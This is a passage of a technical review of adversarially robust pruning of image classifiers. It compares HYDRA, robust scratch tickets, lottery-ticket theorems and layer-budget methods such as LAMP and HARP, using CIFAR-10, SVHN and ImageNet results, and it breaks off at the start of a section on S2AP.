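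Networks trained on certified bounds gained less from pruning but lost no clean accuracy. At a budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the dense network had 43.0% certified accuracy. Magnitude pruning reached 50.1% and HYDRA 48.3%, each with 11% to 13% of the weights left. At 8/255, the three were nearly equal, at 29.3% for the dense network, 29.8% for magnitude pruning and 29.5% for HYDRA.

Li and colleagues' set-up gives the pruned networks an advantage over the dense one and puts HYDRA at a disadvantage. They pruned in 16 rounds, certified the network from every round on the same 200 test images, and reported the best result, whereas the dense network had only one result. They also reset the surviving weights to their starting values after each round and trained again, because this worked better than fine-tuning. HYDRA chooses its mask to suit particular trained weights, so resetting them probably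 loses much of the mask's benefit, as happened when Ramanujan and colleagues trained the weights of their random subnetworks.

Li and colleagues also added a penalty for unstable units to the training loss. Combined with magnitude pruning, this penalty gave the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, 51.2% at 2/255 and 31.5% at 8/255. With HYDRA, it slightly raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and slightly lowered it on SVHN.

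Pruning a weight can widen the interval after a ReLU even when it narrows the interval before it. For example, a unit with weights 1 and −2 and two inputs that each lie between 0.9 and 1.1 has a sum between −1.3 and −0.7, so the ReLU always outputs zero. Deleting the weight −2 narrows the sum's range to between 0.9 and 1.1, but the ReLU now passes the sum on, so the next layer's input, which was previously constant, can vary.

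### A theorem for reinforcement learning

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, made the strongest claim for sparsity. They studied policies, networks that choose the actions of an agent such as a simulated robot, when an adversary slightly alters what the agent observes. Their theorem concerns the gap between the total reward that a policy $\pi$ expects without interference, $V^{\pi}$, and the reward it expects under the best possible adversary, $\tilde V^{\pi}$:

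$$V^{\pi} - \tilde V^{\pi} \;\le\; \alpha\, c\, \tilde L\, \epsilon, \qquad \tilde L = \prod_{\ell}\min\left\{\|W_\ell\|_F,\ \sqrt{\|W_\ell\|_1\|W_\ell\|_\infty}\right\}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the adversary's budget, $\alpha$ depends on the size of the rewards and how heavily the agent discounts later ones, and $c$ depends on the type of policy. The product runs over the layers of a network whose activation functions, like the ReLU, never amplify a change. The norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, $\|W\|_1$ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any column, and $\|W\|_\infty$ is the largest such sum in any row. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase any of these norms, so pruning a fixed network cannot increase $\tilde L$.

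Pruning therefore cannot worsen the upper bound on the gap, but the gap itself can grow. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) stretches any input change by a factor of at most 1.41. Deleting the −1 raises that maximum to 1.62, because the −1 had been cancelling part of the signal, yet $\tilde L$ for this layer falls from 2 to 1.73. The layer's actual sensitivity can rise while the bound falls because the bound was loose to begin with. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose, and that a sharper local bound need not fall under pruning. Training between pruning steps can also make the weights larger again.

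The bound also does not measure how well the policy performs. Removing every weight brings $\tilde L$ to zero and produces a policy that no adversary can influence, because its actions no longer depend on its observations. The collapsed SVHN classifiers are an example of the same problem. A second theorem in the paper adds a term for the performance lost to pruning, which grows with the size of the deleted weights.

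In experiments on three simulated robots controlled by small networks, moderate pruning raised rewards under attack. With the best setting for each method, rewards were usually 1.1 to 1.4 times the unpruned level on average. The walking robot tolerated less pruning than the others, and its robustness collapsed once about half of the weights were removed.

### The cost of certifying by votes

These arguments about bounds don't apply to randomized smoothing, whose certificate depends only on the network's votes on noisy copies of the input. Pruning can help smoothing only if it makes those votes more consistent, and the HYDRA results show no sign of this. At a pruning ratio of 90%, the smoothed networks scored between 0.4 points lower and 0.1 points higher than their dense versions.

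Pruning might still reduce the computation that smoothing requires. At HYDRA's settings, certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 100 million passes through the network. *RRISE* (2026) puts the compute for certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at over 1,500 GPU-hours, with up to 100,000 samples per image. Keeping only 1% of a network's weights would greatly reduce the number of multiplications, but HYDRA removes scattered individual weights, and ordinary hardware can hardly take advantage of that.

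Pruned smoothed classifiers seem to have attracted little research in 2025 and 2026, when work on reducing computation concentrated on sampling. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replaced most of the sampling with an analytic calculation on the network's output probabilities. They removed no weights and report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4.

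## Robust subnetworks inside networks not trained to be robust, 2020 to 2021

HYDRA normally uses the same robust loss for pretraining, mask search and fine-tuning. In a side experiment, Sehwag and colleagues searched for the mask with a different loss from the one used in pretraining and skipped fine-tuning. The remaining weights kept their pretrained values, so any gain in robustness over the dense network had to come from the choice of mask.

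### Pretraining on one loss and searching on another

They trained three dense VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10: one on clean images, one adversarially and one for randomized smoothing. In each network they searched for three masks, each removing 50% of the weights: one for clean accuracy, one for accuracy under attack with a budget of 8/255, and one for smoothing-certified accuracy at 2/255. The figure for each subnetwork is its score, in per cent, on the measure its search aimed at.

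| Pretraining | Dense network | Search for clean accuracy | Search for accuracy under attack | Search for certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 clean | 95.0 | 43.5 | 53.0 |
| Adversarial | 51.9 under attack | 94.1 | 51.4 | 63.6 |
| Smoothing | 61.1 certified | 93.7 | 48.8 | 60.7 |

The dense network from ordinary training had 0% accuracy under attack. Deleting half of its weights raised this to 43.5%, only 8.4 points below the dense network from adversarial training. These accuracies are under PGD, and AutoAttack would probably give somewhat lower ones.

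The search also works in the opposite direction. The dense adversarially trained network, which had 82.7% clean accuracy, contained a subnetwork with 94.1%, almost as high as ordinary training achieves. The table does not give that subnetwork's accuracy under attack, which was probably low.

This bears on the reviewers' question of whether HYDRA needs a robust loss in its score search. The clean and robust losses produced very different masks from the same adversarially trained weights. But the experiment stopped at 50% pruning and before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the difference would remain at 99% pruning after adversarial fine-tuning.

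A subnetwork for smoothing, found inside a network pretrained for a different kind of robustness, reached 63.6%, compared with 61.1% for the dense network trained for smoothing. Using a newer smoothing loss in the search raised the figure to 64.3%. Extra training during the search cannot explain the lead over the dense network, because the same search inside the smoothing-trained network reached only 60.7%.

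The adversarially trained weights were therefore a better starting point, but the reason is unclear. More data may have helped, since Sehwag and colleagues list 500,000 extra training images for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and mention none for smoothing. On SVHN, where they mention no extra images for either method, the lead was smaller, at 61.3% against 60.1%. They describe the adversarially trained networks as having no verifiable robustness. But smoothing can certify any network, and they do not report what it certifies for the dense one, which may already have had some verifiable robustness before the search.

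### Scratch tickets

If a mask can supply robustness that the weights lack, the weights may not need training. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* by running edge-popup with an adversarial loss on networks with random weights. They called the resulting subnetworks robust scratch tickets, after the sparse "lottery tickets" that Zhou and colleagues had studied.

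The search solves the same min-max problem as HYDRA, except that the weights $\theta$ are random. On CIFAR-10, it ran for 160 epochs with seven PGD steps per batch and kept the same fraction of weights in every layer. Signed Kaiming constant initialization, which gives all the weights in a layer the same magnitude and a random sign, worked better than three other random initializations.

Fu and colleagues adversarially trained a dense ResNet-18 to 81.7% clean accuracy and 50.2% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. A ticket that kept 20% of the weights of a randomly initialized ResNet-18 came within 2.4 points of the dense network's clean accuracy and 2.1 points of its accuracy under attack. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, in per cent.

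| Weights kept | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-32 |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, adversarially trained | 46.4 | 49.7 |
| 5%, random | 45.8 | 48.9 |
| 10%, random | 45.3 | 43.9 |
| 20%, random | 42.6 | 46.8 |
| 30%, random | 45.1 | 48.9 |
| 50%, random | 42.2 | 48.3 |
| 70%, random | 42.2 | 44.5 |

The tickets' accuracy is within a few points of the dense networks', but the figures vary too erratically to identify a best ratio. The 43.9% for WideResNet-32 may be a misprint, since the paper gives almost the same accuracy, 43.7%, for that ticket at a budget of 12/255.

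At 5%, the untrained ResNet-18 scores higher than the 42.5% that Piras and colleagues measured for HYDRA's fine-tuned ResNet-18. However, the two groups trained their networks differently, and *S2AP* later reran the scratch-ticket search.

On ImageNet, a ticket with 25% of the weights of a random ResNet-101 reached 40.7% accuracy under attack at a budget of 2/255. A dense, adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 37.1%, with 11.2 million weights to the ticket's 10.6 million. A ticket from the smaller ResNet-50 reached 35.2%. The ResNet-101 ticket and the ResNet-18 are similar in size, but finding the ticket required searching all of ResNet-101, which has about 42 million weights.

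Fu and colleagues also applied the search to trained networks. Tickets from adversarially trained networks were the most robust, and tickets from random networks were more robust than those from ordinarily trained ones. Their explanation for the last result is that an ordinarily trained network's internal signals change a lot when noise is added to an image. Another possible reason is that a trained network has many near-zero weights whose scores barely move, whereas every swap matters when all weights in a layer have the same size.

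### Attacks that do not transfer

Fu and colleagues also found that attacks against one ticket often fail on another. They drew tickets with different pruning ratios from the same random network, and each ticket was much more accurate on images perturbed to fool a different ticket than on images perturbed to fool itself. This was also true of tickets with the same pruning ratio drawn from networks with different random initializations. In that case, ResNet-18 tickets were 62% to 70% accurate on images perturbed to fool another ticket.

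One defence picks one of six subnetworks, called tickets, at random for each prediction. Each ticket keeps between 5% and 30% of the weights. The tickets share the same random weights, so the only extra storage is for their masks. On ResNet-18, accuracy under PGD was 63.9%, compared with 50.2% for the dense network, while clean accuracy fell from 81.7% to 77.5%.

Much of this gain depends on the attacker not knowing which ticket the network will use. The simulated attacker also picked a ticket at random, so it targeted the right one only one time in six. Two stronger versions of PGD, which used all six tickets to build each attack, reduced accuracy to 57.6% and 59.1%. AutoAttack reduced it to 51.9% without using all six tickets, compared with 46.4% for the dense network. An AutoAttack aimed at all six would probably do more damage, but the paper does not report one. An attacker who can submit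 the same image repeatedly would also get several chances at a vulnerable ticket.

The defence does not depend on random weights either. Switching between tickets from an adversarially trained network worked slightly better.

### Mask search as training

Fu and colleagues say that their tickets are robust "without any model training". The weights are never trained, but the search for the tickets is adversarial training that updates scores instead of weights. It runs the same attacks on the same images as ordinary adversarial training and needs about as many gradient computations.

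A network with $N$ weights has $2^N$ possible masks, so the mask can store much of what the search learns from attacked images. The subnetwork with 43.5% accuracy was "hidden" in the ordinary network only in the sense that one of those masks produces it. A search on wrongly labelled images would presumably find a subnetwork that gives those wrong labels.

Ramanujan and colleagues used a counting argument to make it plausible that a wide enough random network contains a subnetwork as good as a given trained network. Let $q$ be the tiny probability that any one subnetwork is that good, and let $S$ be the number of subnetworks. The probability that none is good enough is then about $(1-q)^S$, which approaches zero as the network gets wider, because $S$ grows so fast. The argument is not a proof, because the formula treats the subnetworks as independent although they share weights.

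Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, supplied one. For any target network $F$ with $l$ layers and bounded weights, they showed that a wide enough random network with $2l$ layers very probably contains a subnetwork $\tilde G$ with

$$\sup_{\|x\|_2\le 1}\left|\tilde G(x)-F(x)\right|\le\varepsilon$$

Their construction finds, for each target weight, random weights that nearly reproduce it, which requires a very wide network. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, used sums of several random weights instead. For example, the four weights 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.1 have 16 possible subsets. The best single weight for approximating a target of 0.37 is 0.3, but 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 is closer. Because the number of subsets doubles with each extra weight, the random network needs to be only a logarithmic factor wider than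 the target. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extended the theory to the attention layers used in language models.

None of these theorems involves a robust loss. The perturbation in the title of *Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with ε-perturbation* (2022) applies to the random weights, not to the inputs.

The first two theorems nevertheless cover robustness indirectly, because their error bound holds for every input in the ball, including attacked ones. If the correct class in the target network leads by more than $2\varepsilon$ on every allowed perturbation of an image, it also leads in the subnetwork. Image vectors are longer than 1, but both theorems extend to larger balls. A wide enough random network therefore contains a robust subnetwork whenever a robust target exists. Neither paper states this consequence, and it gives no method for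 finding the mask. Malach and colleagues show that finding the best mask is computationally hard in general.

### Why half the weights and not one in a hundred

The number of masks depends strongly on the pruning ratio. Choosing $k$ of $n$ weights gives roughly $2^{nH(k/n)}$ masks, where

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

is the binary entropy. $H$ is 1 when half of the weights stay, 0.47 at 10% and 0.08 at 1%. For VGG-16, the choice of mask is worth about 15.3 million bits at 50% pruning and 1.2 million at 99%.

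In *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Natale, Ferré and colleagues (2024) proved that the number of random weights needed for each target weight is proportional to $1/H(k/n)$, up to logarithmic factors. Going from 50% to 99% pruning therefore requires a random network about 12 times larger. This fits the finding of Fu and colleagues that larger random networks contain better tickets of a given size.

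Fu and colleagues also saw accuracy fall when tickets kept more than 60% of the weights. They attributed this to how close such tickets are to the original random network.

Besides the number of masks, the search algorithm may also be a limit. Natale and colleagues cite work that planted sparse subnetworks in large random networks, and its results suggest that good subnetworks usually exist but search algorithms fail to find them. At 99% pruning, few weights remain, and their values cannot adapt without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning added about six points to the robust accuracy of HYDRA's VGG-16 at that ratio. At 50%, the subnetwork already had 51.4% robust accuracy without fine-tuning, almost as much as the dense network.

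A ratio of 50% only halves the number of weights, whereas HYDRA aims for a hundredfold reduction. Fu and colleagues' tickets stay within a few points of the dense networks with as little as 5% of the weights, but those weights are scattered, so ordinary hardware can make little use of the sparsity. When Fu's group searched for tickets by removing whole channels, they found none with decent robustness. This fits a result by Malach and colleagues, who proved that for networks with one hidden layer, removing whole units from a random network is only as powerful as training the last layer alone.

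Storage is a partial exception, because a computer can regenerate random weights from a short seed, so a scratch ticket needs only its mask. For a network of VGG-16's size at 50% pruning, the mask takes about 1.9 MB, compared with 61 MB for dense 32-bit weights, though the network still computes with 7.7 million weights.

At high pruning ratios, the division of pruning among layers also causes problems. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Binary Models by Pruning Randomly-initialized Networks*, searched random networks whose weights were all −1 or +1. They showed that giving every layer the same pruning ratio maximizes the number of possible masks. But at high ratios it leaves so few weights in the small layers that adding or removing one can change the output a lot, which makes the search unstable. They therefore kept a larger share of the weights in small layers, using a formula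 with one setting that the user chooses.

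## Learning how much to prune in each layer, 2022 to 2023

Pruning every layer at the same ratio damages the small layers of trained networks just as much. At a pruning ratio of 99.9%, the first layer of VGG-16 keeps about two of its 1,728 weights, while each of the largest layers keeps about 2,400. Each first-layer weight applies to only one colour channel, so the rest of the network receives information from at most two of the image's three channels, and at least 62 of the layer's 64 filters output nothing useful. HYDRA's score training cannot fix this because it only chooses which two weights to keep.

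Leaving the first layer unpruned would use few of the weights the network may keep. The layer has 1,728 weights, which is 11% of the 15,300 kept when 99.9% are pruned and about 1% of the 153,000 kept when 99% are pruned. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) describes the same problem in networks that detect attacks on internet-connected devices, whose first layer is also tiny.

### Layer collapse

The extreme case is layer collapse, in which an algorithm removes every weight in one layer although it could still have removed weights elsewhere. No signal can pass through the empty layer, so the network can no longer learn. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) examines which layers empty first in networks pruned before training. Removing the same share of weights from every layer empties the smallest layer first.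 Using a single magnitude threshold for the whole network empties the widest layers first, because their random starting weights are the smallest.

Pruning by gradient-based scores empties the largest layer, and Tanaka and colleagues proved why this happens in simple networks with ReLU-like activations. If each weight's score is the product $g_i\theta_i$, the scores in every fully connected layer add up to the same total, so the average score falls as the layer gets larger. HYDRA's updates also use this product, so ranking all of its scores together would probably not fix the budgets, since it could strip the large layers instead of the small ones.

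### Budgets from a formula

Researchers working on ordinary networks had already found simple ways to protect small layers. Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019), in *Rigging the Lottery*, kept the first layer dense even when they gave all the others a uniform budget, since pruning it hurts accuracy out of proportion and saves almost nothing. They also introduced the Erdős–Rényi-Kernel rule (ERK), which sets the share $d_l$ that a convolutional layer keeps by its shape:

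$$d_l \;\propto\; \frac{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}+w+h}{n_{\text{in}}\cdot n_{\text{out}}\cdot w\cdot h}$$

Here $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of input and output channels, and $w$ and $h$ are the width and height of a filter. The denominator is the number of weights in the layer, so the layer keeps a number of weights proportional to the numerator. In VGG-16 the numerator is 73 for the first layer and 1,030 for the largest ones. At 99.9% pruning, ERK leaves about 100 weights in the first layer, instead of the two that uniform pruning would leave, and about 1,400 in each of the largest layers, instead of 2,400.

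Lee, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning*, proposed LAMP, which derives the budgets from the trained weights. It sorts the weights in each layer by absolute value, smallest first, and gives the weight in position $u$ the score

$$\text{score}(u)=\frac{\theta_u^2}{\sum_{v\ge u}\theta_v^2}$$

The sum covers the weight itself and every larger weight in its layer. LAMP then ranks the scores from all layers together and removes the lowest-scoring weights.

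Suppose one layer has the weights 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.1, another has 0.05 and 0.04, and pruning must leave four weights. A single magnitude threshold keeps all of the first layer and none of the second. The LAMP scores are 1, 0.24, 0.08 and 0.01 in the first layer and 1 and 0.39 in the second, so LAMP keeps two weights in each.

The largest weight in every layer scores 1, the maximum, so LAMP leaves at least one weight per layer. Within a layer, the scores rank weights by size. LAMP is therefore magnitude pruning that sets each layer's budget automatically, and it uses no images. Lee and colleagues derived the score from an upper bound on how much deleting weights can change the network's output. In ordinary training, LAMP beat uniform budgets, a global magnitude threshold and ERK on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and two newer architectures.

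Another option is to fix an error tolerance instead of a pruning ratio. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives every layer the same tolerance, works out how many weights each layer needs to meet it, and adjusts the tolerance until the total number of weights kept matches the target. This improved both clean and robust accuracy after pruning.

### A search by trial and error

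Zhao, Königl and Wressnegger (2022), in *Non-Uniform Adversarially Robust Pruning*, looked for layer budgets specifically suited to robust networks. Their method, Heracles, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. For each layer in turn, the program takes eleven features as input, such as the layer's shape and the number of weights already removed, and chooses the share of weights to keep. Heracles then prunes by magnitude and measures accuracy on 5,000 held-out training images, both clean and under PGD attack. The reward is the sum of the two accuracies. After 100 random trials and 300 guided ones, the best budgets replace the uniform ones in HYDRA or ADMM-based pruning.

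When HYDRA pruned VGG-16 to 10% of its channels with uniform layer budgets, the network did no better than random guessing. With budgets from Heracles, it reached 59.8% clean accuracy and 38.7% accuracy under PGD attack.

The gains were small for individual weights. At 99% pruning, HYDRA's accuracy under PGD rose from 39.4% to 41.4% on VGG-16 and from 43.4% to 44.4% on ResNet-18. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the best budgets for weight pruning are often close to uniform, but LAMP budgets later gave gains of 4 to 6 points in the same setting. The search is a likelier explanation for the small gains. Zhao and colleagues report that it could not explore successfully at this ratio, and a network performs so badly right after magnitude pruning removes 99% of its weights that the reward is nearly the same for good and bad budgets.

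The number of possible budgets also makes trial and error slow. *Double-Scoring* (2026) gives the example of a three-layer network with only 950 weights and more than 18 million combinations of layer budgets. The paper adds that the right combination for edge-popup depends on the starting scores, so choosing the budgets well requires considering those scores.

### HARP's trainable quotas

Zhao and Wressnegger's next method, HARP, learns the budgets by gradient descent together with the scores. They presented it at the ICLR conference in 2023, in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, and *S2AP* later combined it with sharpness minimization. HARP starts from an adversarially trained network, freezes its weights and solves

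$$\min_{r,\,s}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta}L_{\text{rob}}(\theta\odot m(r,s),\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]+\gamma\,L_{\text{hw}}$$

The scores $s$ determine which weights stay, as in HYDRA. The new variable $r$ holds a quota for each layer, which sets how many of the layer's weights to keep. The last term penalizes a network that is still too large, with strength $\gamma$.

A quota can be any real number, so HARP converts it into a share of weights between a minimum and 1:

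$$a_l=(1-a_{\min})\,\mathrm{sig}(r_l)+a_{\min},\qquad \mathrm{sig}(r)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-r}}$$

If $a_t$ is the share that the whole network should keep, the minimum is $a_{\min}=0.1\,a_t$. For 99% pruning, $a_t$ is 0.01 and $a_{\min}$ is 0.001. In the paper's example for this ratio, every layer starts with a share of 0.1, ten times the target, which corresponds to a quota of

$$r_l=\log\frac{0.1-0.001}{1-0.1}=\log\frac{0.099}{0.9}\approx-2.21$$

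To reduce a layer's share to the target of 1%, training has to lower its quota to about −4.70.

The penalty compares the number of weights kept, $K$, with the number allowed, $a_tN$:

$$L_{\text{hw}}=\max\left\{\frac{K}{a_tN}-1,\;0\right\}$$

In the example, the penalty starts at 9 because the network keeps ten times as many weights as the target allows. The penalty is zero once the network reaches the target, so pruning further does not reduce it.

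The penalty counts weights, so raising the share kept in a layer increases it much more for large layers than for small ones. A small increase in a layer's share raises $K/(a_tN)$ by that increase times $N_l/(a_tN)$, where $N_l$ is the size of the layer. For 99% pruning of VGG-16, this factor is about 0.011 for the first layer and 15 for the largest, which is roughly 1,400 times greater. The first layer can therefore keep a large share of its weights while adding very little to the penalty. The minimum share gives the first layer much less protection, since at 99.9% pruning it guarantees less than one weight there, compared with about 240 in each of the largest layers.

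The robust loss pushes in the opposite direction, raising a layer's quota if restoring weights in that layer would on balance lower the loss under attack. HARP extends the straight-through estimator to the quotas. To compute the gradient for $r_l$, it combines the products $g_i\theta_i$ from the whole layer and multiplies the result by the slope of the sigmoid.

HARP increases $\gamma$ in steps, by 0.01 each time on CIFAR-10. At first the penalty is weak, so training mostly improves robustness. As $\gamma$ grows, the network shrinks and the robust loss rises. VGG-16 reached its 99% target when $\gamma$ was 0.11, and the rest of the search improved robustness at that size. At 99.9% pruning, steps of 1.0 limited the network's improvement, and with steps of 0.001 it never reached the target.

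HARP's scores start from the same scaled values as HYDRA's, and its schedule on CIFAR-10 also matches. The paper's formula for the mask compares the scores themselves, not their absolute values, with a threshold. Taken literally, it would remove almost every negative weight at the start. According to the text, however, the starting order follows weight magnitudes, so the formula looks like a notation error.

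HARP's starting layer budgets hardly affect its final accuracy. Zhao and Wressnegger started it from uniform, ERK and LAMP budgets, and the ERK and LAMP networks finished within 0.8 points of the uniform one in clean accuracy and within 0.3 points under PGD. The learning curves had largely converged after one epoch. By contrast, HYDRA depends heavily on its starting scores. HARP learns only 16 quotas on VGG-16, one per layer, and each receives a signal from its entire layer, whereas the score of a near-zero weight barely moves. All the HARP runs used the same scaled scores, so they do not show that HARP could recover from random scores.

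### Testing quotas and scores separately

Zhao and Wressnegger also ran HARP with each of its two parts alone. "Quotas only" leaves the scores at their starting values, so it is magnitude pruning with learned budgets. "Scores only" keeps the budgets uniform. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, first on clean images and then under a 10-step PGD attack, for networks pretrained with PGD. The last column gives HYDRA's results from the same paper.

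| Network | Pruning ratio | Quotas only | Scores only | Both (HARP) | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99% | 76.4 / 46.6 | 72.1 / 43.7 | 80.3 / 50.4 | 75.5 / 45.8 |
| | 99.9% | 41.7 / 27.5 | 57.7 / 35.9 | 64.0 / 39.4 | 34.6 / 26.3 |
| VGG-16 | 99% | 76.2 / 46.7 | 65.1 / 39.8 | 78.5 / 48.7 | 67.3 / 41.5 |
| | 99.9% | 36.8 / 28.0 | 50.3 / 34.0 | 59.1 / 37.4 | 23.4 / 20.6 |

Learning both the budgets and the scores is best in every row. At 99%, learned budgets alone do better than learned scores alone, by 3 points under PGD on ResNet-18 and 7 on VGG-16. At 99.9%, learned scores alone do better, and Zhao and Wressnegger conclude that scores become more important as pruning gets more aggressive.

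The HYDRA column casts doubt on that conclusion. The "scores only" setup, which trains scores with uniform budgets and scaled initialization, is essentially HYDRA, so the two columns should roughly agree. They do at 99%, where HYDRA is about two points ahead. But at 99.9%, "scores only" beats HYDRA by about 10 points on ResNet-18 and 13 on VGG-16, and the paper doesn't explain why. If HYDRA's figures are the right ones for uniform budgets, learned budgets matter more than learned scores at 99.9% too. The ablation also doesn't include a run with neither learned scores nor learned budgets, which would show how much each adds to plain magnitude pruning.

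### HARP against HYDRA

Under AutoAttack, HARP is well ahead of HYDRA on CIFAR-10. These are robust accuracies in per cent for networks pretrained with PGD.

| Network | Dense | HYDRA, 99% | HARP, 99% | HYDRA, 99.9% | HARP, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 45.3 | 40.9 | 45.6 | 24.0 | 34.3 |
| VGG-16 | 42.1 | 36.2 | 42.5 | 19.7 | 32.2 |

HARP removes 99% of the weights without losing robust accuracy, and clean accuracy falls by only 1.5 to 3 points. HYDRA's results at 99% are close to the 38.8% and 35.6% that Piras and colleagues measured independently, so the baseline seems fair. There is less room for improvement when fewer weights are pruned, and at 90% HARP was about level with MAD, a method that estimates each weight's importance for robustness from the curvature of the loss.

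On SVHN, the ranking of HARP and HYDRA at 99% pruning depended on the attack. Zhao and Wressnegger trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES and pruned it by 99%. Under the PGD attack, HARP reached 57.8% accuracy and HYDRA 49.1%, but under AutoAttack HARP reached 36.4% and HYDRA 40.7%. When the network was trained with PGD instead of TRADES, HARP was 6.7 points ahead under the PGD attack and level with HYDRA under AutoAttack. At 99.9% pruning, HARP was far ahead under both attacks.

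HARP's gain over HYDRA on ImageNet is modest. In a ResNet-50 with 90% of its weights removed, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.6% for HARP and 19.9% for HYDRA. With 99% removed, it was 11.2% for HARP and 10.1% for HYDRA, compared with 28.8% for the dense network. Clean accuracy at 99% pruning was 34.6% for HARP and 27.0% for HYDRA. Of the clean images each network classified correctly, 32% stayed correct under attack for HARP and 37% for HYDRA, so all of HARP's gain at this level comes from classifying more clean images correctly.

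### HYDRA with better budgets

HYDRA and ADMM-based pruning both use uniform budgets, so Zhao and Wressnegger could replace them with LAMP budgets and leave the rest of each method unchanged. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the 10-step PGD attack, first with uniform budgets and then with LAMP budgets.

| Network | Pruning ratio | ADMM | HYDRA | HYDRA's lead in points | HARP |
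|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99% | 42.3 → 48.3 | 45.8 → 50.1 | 3.5 → 1.8 | 50.4 |
| | 99.9% | 20.6 → 34.1 | 26.3 → 35.9 | 5.7 → 1.9 | 39.4 |
| VGG-16 | 99% | 37.5 → 46.4 | 41.5 → 48.0 | 3.9 → 1.6 | 48.7 |
| | 99.9% | 17.5 → 32.4 | 20.6 → 36.0 | 3.1 → 3.6 | 37.4 |

At 99% sparsity, about half of HYDRA's lead over ADMM disappears once both have better budgets. With ERK budgets, the lead on ResNet-18 shrinks to 0.8 points. Budgets matter much more at this sparsity than the choice of method, since LAMP budgets raise ADMM's accuracy by 6 points on ResNet-18 and 9 on VGG-16. HYDRA keeps its full lead only on VGG-16 at 99.9% sparsity.

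HARP's lead shrinks even more when HYDRA uses LAMP budgets. At 99% sparsity, these budgets give HYDRA at least 90% of HARP's gain in PGD accuracy over the original HYDRA, although the formula behind them does not account for robustness. HARP keeps a clear advantage at 99.9% on ResNet-18, where it leads by 3.5 points under PGD and 7 points in clean accuracy.

LAMP also fixed a failure in BCS-P, a 2021 method that trains a sparse robust network from scratch. BCS-P can vary the budgets between layers, but in practice its budgets came out almost uniform. At 99.9% pruning, it kept two weights in the first layer of VGG-16, and the network did no better than chance. Starting BCS-P from LAMP budgets raised clean accuracy to 43.8% and accuracy under PGD to 30.3%.

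The same change hurt HYDRA on ImageNet. With 99% of ResNet-50's weights removed, HYDRA's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 10.0% to 7.8% with LAMP budgets and to 8.6% with ERK budgets. Both rules spread the remaining weights fairly evenly across layers, whereas HARP kept more of them in the early layers and in the last layer, which has to separate a thousand classes.

Fixed rules are also inconsistent on ordinary networks. In *How Sparsity Allocation Shapes Label-Free Post-Pruning Recoverability* (2026), LAMP budgets usually left more recoverable accuracy than ERK budgets on ResNet-18. But on ResNet-34 with CIFAR-100, a hundred-class version of CIFAR-10, ERK led by 61.4% to 59.8% at 90% pruning and by 41.2% to 38.1% at 95%. *Relative Repairability* (2026) also reports that the best rule changes with the dataset and the pruning ratio. Learning the budgets avoids choosing a rule in advance,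 which may be HARP's main advantage over LAMP.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the scores, because ADMM-based pruning adjusts the weights for 100 epochs before it deletes the smallest, while HYDRA freezes them and trains scores for 20. HYDRA's remaining lead of 1.6 to 1.8 points could come from any of these differences. Part of it could also be noise, because HYDRA's accuracy with uniform budgets had a standard deviation of about one point, and Zhao and Wressnegger give no spread for the LAMP versions. They tested the CIFAR-10 versions with LAMP budgets only under PGD, the attack used in training. PGD had overstated HARP's advantage on SVHN.

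HARP's remaining lead over HYDRA with LAMP budgets is just as hard to explain. HARP learns different budgets, but it also trains them together with the scores and shrinks the network gradually, whereas HYDRA imposes the final pruning ratio from the first step. Running HYDRA with HARP's final budgets would show how much of the lead comes from the budgets themselves rather than from the way HARP finds them. Comparing that run with magnitude pruning, using the same budgets and adversarial fine-tuning, would show what the scores add. Zhao and Wressnegger ran plain LAMP pruning only on ordinarily trained networks, where it beat HYDRA with uniform budgets at 99% pruning on CIFAR-10.

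## Unstable masks and sharpness in score space, 2024 to 2026

HYDRA and HARP choose masks by ranking scores. In *S2AP*, published in October 2025, Piras and colleagues pointed out that a tiny change in these scores can change the network abruptly, because a mask depends only on which scores are above a cut-off. If two weights have scores of 0.1110 and 0.1109 and the layer can keep only one, lowering the first score by 0.0002 changes which one it keeps. The weight now kept may be much larger than the one it replaces or have the opposite sign.

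The team argued that the search can therefore end at a sharp minimum, where the robust loss is low but rises steeply if the scores shift a little. They proposed Score-space Sharpness-aware Adversarial Pruning (S2AP), an extra step for existing searches. In their 2024 survey and benchmark, Piras and colleagues had found that robust-pruning methods were hard to compare fairly because of their complicated designs. S2AP keeps the loss and the ranking of the method it is added to. The S2AP team includes Zhao and Wressnegger, who developed HARP.

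### The extra step in the search

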